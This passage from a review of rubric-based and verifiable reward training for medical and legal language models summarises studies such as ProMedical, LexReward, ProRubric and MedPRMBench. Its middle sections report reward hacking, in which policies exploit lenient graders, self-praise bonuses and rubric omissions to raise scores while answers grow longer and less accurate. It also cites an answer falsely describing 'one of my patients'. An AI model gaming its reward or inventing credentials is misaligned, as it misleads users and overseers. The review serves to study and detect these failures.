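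In one of the researchers' cases, a 31-year-old woman who has been trying to conceive for six years asks whether she needs IVF. The answer interprets her blood tests correctly, gives realistic success rates and earns three bonuses. It then describes the successful treatment of "one of my patients", which is false, because a language model has no patients. With illustrative values of 0.1 for α, 0.2 for β, 1.3 for λ and 0.9 for S1, the bonuses raise the score to 1.2 and the violation lowers it to −0.1. A brief, safe answer with an S1 of 0.4 and no bonuses would get 0.4, and even a safe answer that met none of the criteria would get 0, so both would rank higher.

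The formula and the comparison rule can rank answers differently. With the same settings, the formula gives 1.0 to a safe answer with an S1 of 0.7 and three bonuses, and 0.9 to one with an S1 of 0.9 and no bonuses. The comparison rule ranks the second higher because it is more proficient. A hospital that cares more about accuracy than empathy would need a smaller α.

GRPO can also cancel the veto, which works only if the policy sometimes writes a safe answer. ProMedical samples eight answers per question. If each contains one violation, they all lose the same λ, and the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average score. Training then reinforces the most thorough of the eight unsafe answers.

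A veto also makes mistakes in the rubric more damaging. A woman whose 83-year-old aunt had just been diagnosed with liver cancer began her question with "If you are a doctor". One answer began with a disclaimer that it came from an AI, then gave careful, sympathetic advice. The machine-written rubric vetoed it for not answering as a doctor. The physicians reviewing the rubric objected that such a disclaimer is a safety requirement, and rewrote the criterion to ask for a professional tone instead.

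Geng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write rubrics using instructions and examples from experts. Physicians corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples for the next batch. Eventually 96.4% of new rubrics passed the physicians' review. GPT-4.1 then applied the criteria to the answers, agreeing with experts 93.2% of the time.

### What ProMedical achieved

The ProMedical reward model receives a question, an answer and one criterion, and judges the answer on that criterion alone. A pair of answers with ten criteria therefore provides ten training examples instead of one. When the researchers removed the criteria and trained on overall preferences, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.2%.

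The 8-billion-parameter reward model was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 as a judge on proficiency criteria (90.3% vs. 92.1%). It was much more accurate on safety criteria (87.4% vs. 77.4%), although the test had only 230 safety comparisons. The reward model still missed about 13% of violations, and a missed violation does not trigger a veto.

The evidence about the policy is less clear. Geng and colleagues report that training Qwen3-8B with this reward raised overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7%. These gains match the reward model's advantage over untrained Qwen3-8B at judging answers (86.6% against 64.3% overall, and 87.4% against 65.6% on safety), so they may not describe the policy's own answers. Training with separate criteria gave a safety score of 90.3%, against 81.5% for blending them into one score, with almost no loss of proficiency. But the better policy's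 three scores are identical to those reported elsewhere for the reward model. The policy also did better on HealthBench than policies trained with UltraMedical's labels or with rubrics in the style of Gunjal and colleagues, which is more convincing because other people designed the test.

### A legal rubric for the whole field

Legal experts can also write one set of criteria for many tasks. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with experts to divide the quality of Chinese legal answers into three dimensions. The experts started from their own knowledge, then refined the criteria by comparing language models' answers with reference answers.

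*Style* covers wording and sentence structure. A program compares each answer with 1,000 real court judgments on measures such as sentence length, which averages about 65 characters in the judgments. *Element* covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision. An LLM judge scores each of these from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and the reward is the average. *Chain* covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning, and penalises repetition.

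Rubric scores often tied, which gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Cai and colleagues therefore used the scores to form preference pairs and trained a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each dimension. The table shows how well each method chose between answers. For style, each method had to pick a real legal text over a machine-written one. For the other two dimensions, each method selected from five models' attempts, and the table gives the benchmark scores of the selected answers.

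| Method | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Reward model trained on rubric-based pairs | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general model | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The reward models beat the rubrics that produced their labels, probably because they learned to separate answers that the rubrics scored equally. But the general reward model did about as well without any legal criteria.

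The legal reward models were more useful for training. With the element reward, GRPO raised the policy's average from 60.6 to 66.7, while a reward for the correct final answer raised it only to 60.9. On reasoning, the gain was just 0.4 points. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained with the general Skywork model, so it doesn't show whether the legal rubric was necessary.

A single rubric for a whole field takes no expert time for each new question, but it contains no facts about the question. In law, for example, the LLM judge has to identify the applicable statute without help from the rubric, whereas a question-specific rubric can name it.

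### Searching the literature before writing

A language model writing a rubric can look up the relevant facts instead of relying on memory. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model run several rounds of searches on each question to find facts, requirements and common errors. The model then turned these into short, equally weighted criteria.

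They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions. Its score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, rose from 69.9 to 73.7 with rubrics from GPT-5 and to 73.2 with existing rubrics from four datasets. Gunjal and colleagues made two of those datasets with language models, so this isn't a comparison with experts' rubrics. It doesn't isolate the benefit of searching either, because the rubrics also differed in form. GPT-5's averaged about 24 criteria of 5 words each, and the existing ones about 9 criteria of 27 words.

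Adding criteria can improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others. When Mei and colleagues increased the number of criteria from 5–8 to 40–50, the average score on research tasks rose from 48.7 to 50.6, but the score on expert reasoning questions fell from 72.8 to 69.0. They also had the trained model write its own rubrics, which worked for two or three rounds, but continuing with a larger model led to collapse.

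Geng and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval more directly by giving the rubric writer medical literature and clinical guidelines. They used the rubrics to relabel the UltraMedical pairs and trained a reward model on the new labels. Retrieval raised the reward model's accuracy from 83.6% to 84.3% when it judged one criterion at a time, and lowered it from 81.9% to 81.6% when it judged without criteria. The average benefit was small, but it may be larger for rare diseases or recently changed guidelines, where a language model's memory is least reliable.

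### The remaining work for experts

ProMedical's reinforcement learning used 10,000 questions with eight answers each. Physicians would need 20,000 hours to compare those 80,000 answers in pairs, at 30 minutes per pair. Assuming ten minutes per rubric, they could correct a batch of 500 rubrics in about 83 hours. The corrections also improve the rubrics that the language model writes next. Much of the remaining expense is computing, since explicit aggregation needs 192 grader requests for a question with 12 criteria and 16 answers.

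Rubrics are also easier to update than preference pairs. If a guideline changes the recommended dose, an expert can edit one criterion, and the grader will apply it to every later answer. With preference pairs, someone would have to find and relabel every comparison that depended on the old dose.

Experts still have to decide what belongs in the rubric, and a rubric doesn't settle their disagreements. If specialists are divided between surgery and monitoring, a criterion that requires one of them imposes one side's view on every answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply where guidelines are ambiguous. Even with agreed criteria, physicians often differ over whether an answer meets them, as the HealthBench grades showed.

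Missing criteria are also hard to notice by reading the rubric alone. An expert can find them more easily by reviewing answers that meet every criterion and are still wrong. *Rubricon* uses a language model to review such answers, but in a specialised field this may be one of the best uses of an expert's time.

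## How trained models exploit rubrics, and what reduces it

A policy can exploit grading errors or rubric omissions to raise its score without writing better answers. A grading error occurs when the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and an omission occurs when the rubric has no criterion for something that matters. Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question requires a warning that the antibiotic can cause bleeding. If the grader accepts "some antibiotics affect warfarin", that is a grading error, and a better grader would fix it. But if an answer gives the warning and then invents a safe dose, even a perfect grader would give it full marks unless the rubric has a criterion against this.

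### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with machine-written rubrics. In each field, one run used GPT-4o mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's grades were not used in training.

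On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, judged by the panel's majority. The strong grader wrongly credited about 5% in both fields. To see what training did with these errors, the researchers looked only at criteria that the grader credited at one check but not at the previous one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

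A criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it. If the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the second, the rate is 2/6, or 33%.

| Field | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine with the weak grader, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

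The rate can rise even if the policy finds no new tricks, because false credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But the weak grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, as happens when a policy over-optimises a learned reward model.

The HealthBench results were similar. The medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The one trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%. The decline under the weak grader was small, but that policy finished almost 4 points behind.

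### Three kinds of grading error

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe the cause of each error and sorted the descriptions into three categories. The examples below apply these categories to the warfarin question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met | 36% | Names the interaction and recommends a blood test | Names the interaction only |
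| Implied but not stated | 35% | States that the combination can cause bleeding | Says the combination "needs care" |
| Imprecise match | 29% | Says the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect | Says antibiotics can interact with other medicines |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and stayed stable throughout training. Both graders had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. Rubric writers could probably prevent some of these errors by splitting criteria that combine several requirements.

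### How far the panel agrees with experts

The panel consists of language models, so it may reject a credit that is correct. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' grades with about 3,200 expert grades in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights "met" and "not met" grades equally. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

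The strong grader therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of its 15–28% exploitation rate may come from the panel's mistakes. The rise under the weak grader is harder to explain by such mistakes because HealthBench scores also fell, although a language model graded those too. The experts had marked answers from older GPT-4 models but not from the trained policies, whose answers are the most likely to have features that mislead language models.

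*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a task with an exact checker. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately degraded checkers and scored every answer with the exact one. In every repeat, training against one over-generous checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward did. The model exploited a second over-generous checker even more.

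### Warning signs during training

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

At each check, the policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric included in its instructions. A program calculates the average log-probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the averages are −0.5 with it and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy instead learns tricks that only satisfy the grader, the gap should stop closing.

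This works only if the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. By the panel's grades, the untrained model earned 75% of the available medical reward with the rubric and 25% without it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run. In medicine with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% in panel reward across three model sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the grader's highest score. The gap was therefore an accurate signal of when to stop, but the benefit of using it was modest. It also can't reveal omissions, because it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric.

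Researchers can also look for exploitation in the training logs. To test detectors, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created cases of exploitation with a known cause. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature: particular words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed format. They tried each feature on medical conversations and on general instructions.

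The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature often appeared in good answers early in training. It began exploiting friendly closings, which were about equally common in good and bad medical answers, at step 68. It didn't begin exploiting self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, until step 460. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only six runs, but it suggests that habits resembling good practice are among the first risks to check for.

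Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the logs. It has access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the trained model may be using, measures how often it appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. Its estimates of that starting point were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for a general coding agent using the same language model. Simpler monitors that examined fixed checkpoints one at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

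A search costs about five cents, so a hospital could afford one for every training run. But each test run contained only one planted feature. The comparison also left out the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Developers still have to correct the reward themselves.

### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the policy trained with the strong medical grader actually wrote better answers than the original model. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

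| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the result. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more claims, including more false ones.

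The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the difference. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the training rubrics encouraged. On HealthBench questions, where physicians' rubrics give more weight to faults, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

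Overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing the decisive criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an extra checklist item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

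The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training, usually following the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every requirement in the group. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. This rule is similar to ProMedical's veto, but it applies to each group rather than only to safety violations.

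ProRubric divided the 32 criteria in a rubric about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). Suppose the emergency group contains six criteria, all of which must be met to earn its points, and the policy meets each of the other five half the time, independently. Meeting the sixth adds an average of only 1.8 points (59 × 0.5⁵). If the policy meets each of the others 90% of the time, the sixth adds about 35. The policy therefore gains little from meeting isolated easy criteria and much more from completing a group.

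The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and used an LLM judge to score its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' general criteria, such as whether an urgent referral is clear.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
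| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, ProRubric scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum produced a response of almost 11,000 characters that failed both physician criteria. The ProRubric policy's response was about half as long and met both.

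Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered much of the loss, so the way scores are combined clearly matters. But in medicine, ProRubric did no better than giving one overall score for the checklist, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already found effective. A hospital could try that simpler method first. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

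Omissions from a rubric matter too. When the researchers added one criterion asking every answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, the appropriateness score rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Neither change reduced coverage. The added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so these gains may partly reflect training for the test.

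Even so, every version trained with rubric rewards still scored below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material can raise the score, and its answers were three times as long as the untrained model's. When two LLM judges compared answers without a rubric, one usually preferred the ProRubric policy's and the other usually preferred the untrained model's. The judge that scored appropriateness agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced measure).

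A KL penalty of 0.01 raised ProRubric's appropriateness to 48.0 but lowered its coverage to 30.5. A model trained to imitate answers that had earned the highest rubric score out of six reached a higher appropriateness, 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's hardly changed.

### Repairing rubrics and varying the criteria

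Developers can also look for omissions in a rubric before training begins. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and the bad answer adds that Paris is in Asia. If a separate judge confirms that the flaw is serious, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

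On general preference tests, accuracy at choosing the better answer was 77.1% with the revised rubrics, compared with 70.1% with rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% with the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad answer. Policies trained on the revised rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. None of the tests was devoted to medicine. There, as with *Rubricon*, the rubric would still omit a drug interaction that the models don't know about.

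*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped, but a generally better answer still scores well. If two criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping each half the time removes both only a quarter of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved results further.

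Without dropout of rubric criteria, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from a stronger judge on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. In medicine, the peak was almost the same with dropout (31.5%) as without it (31.2%), so a project that can tell when to stop training would gain little from dropout there. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0%.

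None of these experiments had specialists compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. A blind comparison of 200 pairs would take 100 hours at the 30 minutes per pair that ProMedical's physicians needed. This sample would be large enough to detect a preference as strong as the 78% that Mahmoud and colleagues' judges showed for the original model.

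## Rewards from checkable answers and from marked steps

Some technical questions have an answer that a program can check, so developers can train a model on them without preference pairs or a grader. If the policy calculates a drug dose, the program compares it with the known correct dose and returns a reward of 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rubrics extend the same idea to answers that must meet several requirements.

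### What a program can check

*MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) trains models on medical calculations and gives a reward of 1 if the final number is within 1% of a calculator's. Suppose a question asks for the creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, of a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. A standard formula gives (140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.4), or 50 mL/min, so any answer between 49.5 and 50.5 earns the reward.

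For engineering software, a test suite runs the policy's program on inputs with known outputs. A simulator can calculate the consequences of a series of decisions. As with rubrics, experts do their work before training starts. Unlike a reward model, these checkers don't become less reliable as the policy's answers change.

The stored answers can still be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit of 1,047 test questions from MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The audit flagged 26.6% of the stored answers as likely errors, some because the scoring rule was flawed and others because the patient record lacked the needed information. Training on such a question penalises a policy for calculating correctly or for saying that it can't answer.

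Many expert decisions have no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) notes that the treatment an oncologist chose may not be the only defensible one, so it uses an LLM judge. The judge is given the oncologist's plan and reasoning, and scores the policy from 0 to 5 on its information gathering, treatment choice and reasoning. This method is closer to a rubric than to an answer checker, and it has the same weaknesses as a rubric.

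### Checking free text against a reference

A correct answer may be written in many ways, so a rule that searches for "hypokalaemia" will reject "low blood potassium". Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 45% of the questions in their multi-subject data had a single-term numerical answer that fixed rules could check. They used a language model as the checker instead. It is given the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's answer, and outputs whether the two answers match. The reward is either that yes/no output or the probability the checker assigns to "yes".

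The questions came from ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 Chinese college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, chemistry and economics. Experts wrote them as multiple choice. The researchers removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer, and used a language model to translate the questions into English.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate the judgements of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so that checking answers would take less compute. A policy wrote four answers to each of 40,000 questions, half of them from school mathematics. Qwen2.5 judged all 160,000 answers, and no expert labelled any of them.

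The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on 6,000 new exam questions after training on 30,000 others with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Yes/no reward | Probability as reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | – |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1 | – |
| Reference text must appear in the answer | 24.2 | – |
| 72-billion-parameter checker | 26.6 | 30.3 |
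| 7-billion-parameter checker | 27.3 | 31.2 |

The language-model checkers also beat the text-matching rule with two other training methods, but using the probability clearly helped with only one of them. When Su and colleagues increased the training set from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy with the small checker rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with the text-matching rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. The fall may be partly because a policy can satisfy that rule by mentioning many possible answers.

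The same 72-billion-parameter model was used to train the small checker and to grade the test, so some of the gain could come from the policies learning to produce answers that this model marks as correct. Its grades closely matched GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.88), but two language models can make the same mistake. The policies were still wrong about two thirds of the time, although current models would presumably do better.

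### The right diagnosis for the wrong reasons

An answer checker that scores only the last line misses errors in the policy's earlier reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning correctly concludes that a patient has an immature teratoma, a type of tumour, but includes a made-up result for a blood test called AFP and relies on it in two later steps. The checker would give this answer full marks. If a question asked only for a diagnosis, it would also give full marks to an answer that correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis and then recommended methotrexate every day.

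*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examines whether clinical AI systems make unsafe decisions on the way to acceptable diagnoses. Physicians rated 1,372 decisions from 300 cases, with three ratings for each decision. The main measure is the share of acceptable final diagnoses that a system reached through at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. The audit found that an acceptable diagnosis can follow such a decision, so diagnostic accuracy alone does not show that a system's decisions are safe.

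Training on outcomes alone may make the problem worse. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built simulators in which a policy asks about a patient and then chooses an action. In one task, the patient has chest or abdominal pain, and the policy can ask about 18 findings before choosing among five actions. The reward is

value of the action for the patient's true condition − 0.03 × number of questions

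An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81. Because the simulator's probabilities are known, the researchers could calculate the best strategy, which asks 3.9 questions on average.

A 4-billion-parameter medical model was trained with GRPO. Over three runs, its average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but the average number of questions it asked fell from 2.5 to 1.8. For one patient with an abdominal emergency, the trained policy most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. The best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which earned 0.83. The average reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, though only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk.

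Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for useful questions:

λ × reduction in uncertainty about the patient's condition

In a second task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, a useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 nats. With λ at 0.1, that reduction adds 0.033 to the reward, slightly more than the penalty for asking the question, and the policy asked 2.7 questions, close to the optimal 2.8. The policy asked only 1.2 questions with λ at 0.03, and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. The right λ depends on the task, and in this one even a near-optimal number of questions didn't raise the average reward.

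For the patients with chest or abdominal pain, the extra reward raised the average to 0.313, although the policy still asked only 2.1 questions. In a third task, deciding on repeat prescriptions, the policy had first learned careful questioning from examples, and the extra reward did little to prevent worse results for high-risk patients. Further training raised the average reward with or without the extra reward, but the reward for high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.043 with it and to 0.032 without it. That test had seven high-risk patients and one run of each method, so the small difference between 0.043 and 0.032 is weak evidence that the extra reward helped.

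### Who marks the steps

The simulator can calculate the value of a question exactly, but no program can do that for a paragraph of reasoning about a real patient. Developers can instead train a process reward model, which scores each step of the policy's written reasoning, usually one line or one numbered stage. Given the question and the reasoning so far, the model estimates the probability that the latest step is correct.

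Training a process reward model requires labelled steps, and the most direct way to get them is to have people mark each one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) cites PRM800K, a set of human step labels for mathematics, as an example. Marking can stop at the first mistake, after which, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, it becomes unclear what "correct" means. For example, if step 2 misreads a potassium level, step 3 may recommend a treatment that would be right if the misread level were accurate.

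Math-Shepherd, also cited in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, replaces human markers with repeated attempts to finish the solution. A language model continues from a given step N times, and an answer checker checks each final answer. The step's label is either the share of attempts that reach the correct answer or "correct" if at least one does.

This method measures whether the model can reach the correct answer from a step, not whether the step itself is right. On a hard question, the model might succeed only 5% of the time even after a sound step. There would then be a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight attempts fail and the sound step is marked wrong. Conversely, if the model reaches the correct diagnosis despite the invented AFP result, the invention counts as a good step.

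A language model can also mark the steps using medical guidelines. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with repeated completion in *Med-PRM*.

### Combining the scores

To rank whole answers, a project has to combine each answer's step scores into one number. As an example with invented scores, suppose a woman who takes warfarin has a bladder infection, and two answers recommend nitrofurantoin, the reference answer.

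| Step | Answer A | Score | Answer B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies a bladder infection | 0.98 | Identifies a bladder infection | 0.75 |
| 2 | Notes that she takes warfarin | 0.96 | Notes that she takes warfarin | 0.65 |
| 3 | Says trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole doesn't affect warfarin | 0.10 | Says it strengthens warfarin's effect | 0.70 |
| 4 | Recommends nitrofurantoin | 0.92 | Recommends nitrofurantoin | 0.70 |
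| Average | | 0.74 | | 0.70 |
| Minimum | | 0.10 | | 0.65 |

The answer checker scores A and B equally. The average step score ranks A higher because three well-written steps offset its dangerous claim, while the lowest step score ranks B higher. The average is also easy to exploit, since adding six obvious steps that each score 0.98 would raise A's average to 0.88 without changing its minimum.

Training on the minimum may favour short answers. If the process reward model wrongly gives 5% of sound steps a low score, and these errors are independent, a sound answer with four steps has a 19% chance of at least one such error, and a sound answer with ten steps has a 40% chance. Neither rule detects a missing step. If A left out step 3, its minimum would rise to 0.92.

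Pan and colleagues warn that models trained to classify each step separately may give high scores to later steps that build on an earlier error.

### Med-PRM checks steps against guidelines

Yun and colleagues collected 16 reasoning chains for each of about 11,700 medical exam questions. For each question, a search system retrieved passages from guidelines, textbooks and other medical literature. A large language model used the passages, the question and the correct answer to mark each step as right or wrong. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict these marks, also giving it the passages. They estimated that the data cost less than $20, compared with about $20,000 for UltraMedical.

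To test the labels, medical experts marked 180 steps from six questions. On easy questions, the guideline-based labels correlated with the experts' marks at 0.74, and the completion-based labels at 0.64 to 0.70. On hard questions, the guideline-based labels fell slightly to 0.71, while the completion-based labels dropped to between 0.31 and 0.34, as would be expected from the arithmetic on failed completions. Six questions is a very small sample, though, and the labelling model had access to the correct answers.

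Yun and colleagues took 64 answers to each question from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and picked the one whose lowest step score was highest. The table compares this method with picking the most common answer and with a vote weighted by each answer's score.

| Policy | One answer | Most common | Highest score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
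| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on high-scoring answers | 67.2 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Meerkat-8B, a medical model | 66.7 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from sampling 64 answers, which needs no reward model. The process reward model, Med-PRM, adds between 2 and 4 points. When process reward models trained on completion-based labels had to pick a single answer, they did worse than choosing the most common one. Training the policy on high-scoring answers didn't improve its single answers, so Med-PRM was useful here for selecting answers but not yet for training. Yun and colleagues did not explore reinforcement learning in depth.

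### MedPRMBench: mistakes inserted on purpose

Exam accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether a process reward model finds errors. Zheng and colleagues tested this directly by inserting errors into correct reasoning chains. They defined 14 types of error, each with its own editing operation. For example, a language model might replace a medical fact, invent a finding, change a number, remove a safety check, delete a step that later steps depend on, or dismiss alternative diagnoses. Each chain received one to three types of error, and a program compared the original and edited versions to confirm which steps had changed.

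Eighty-six physicians reviewed about 15,000 of these candidates. For 1,000 of the candidates, a second physician marked the steps without seeing the first physician's marks. The first and second physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69. This is similar to physicians' agreement on short factual answers in the German study, and far above their agreement on clinical dilemmas.

The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and discarded 1,600 candidates that failed this vote. Like JudgePanel's filter, this vote may discard corrections of errors that experts recognise but language models don't.

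The final test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted chain, and 113,910 labelled steps in all. The main score is macro-F1, which gives wrong and correct steps equal weight. The table shows the results on the corrupted chains.

| Model | Main score | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 41.5% |
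| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.5 | 60.4% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar chains | 86.6 | 75.7% |

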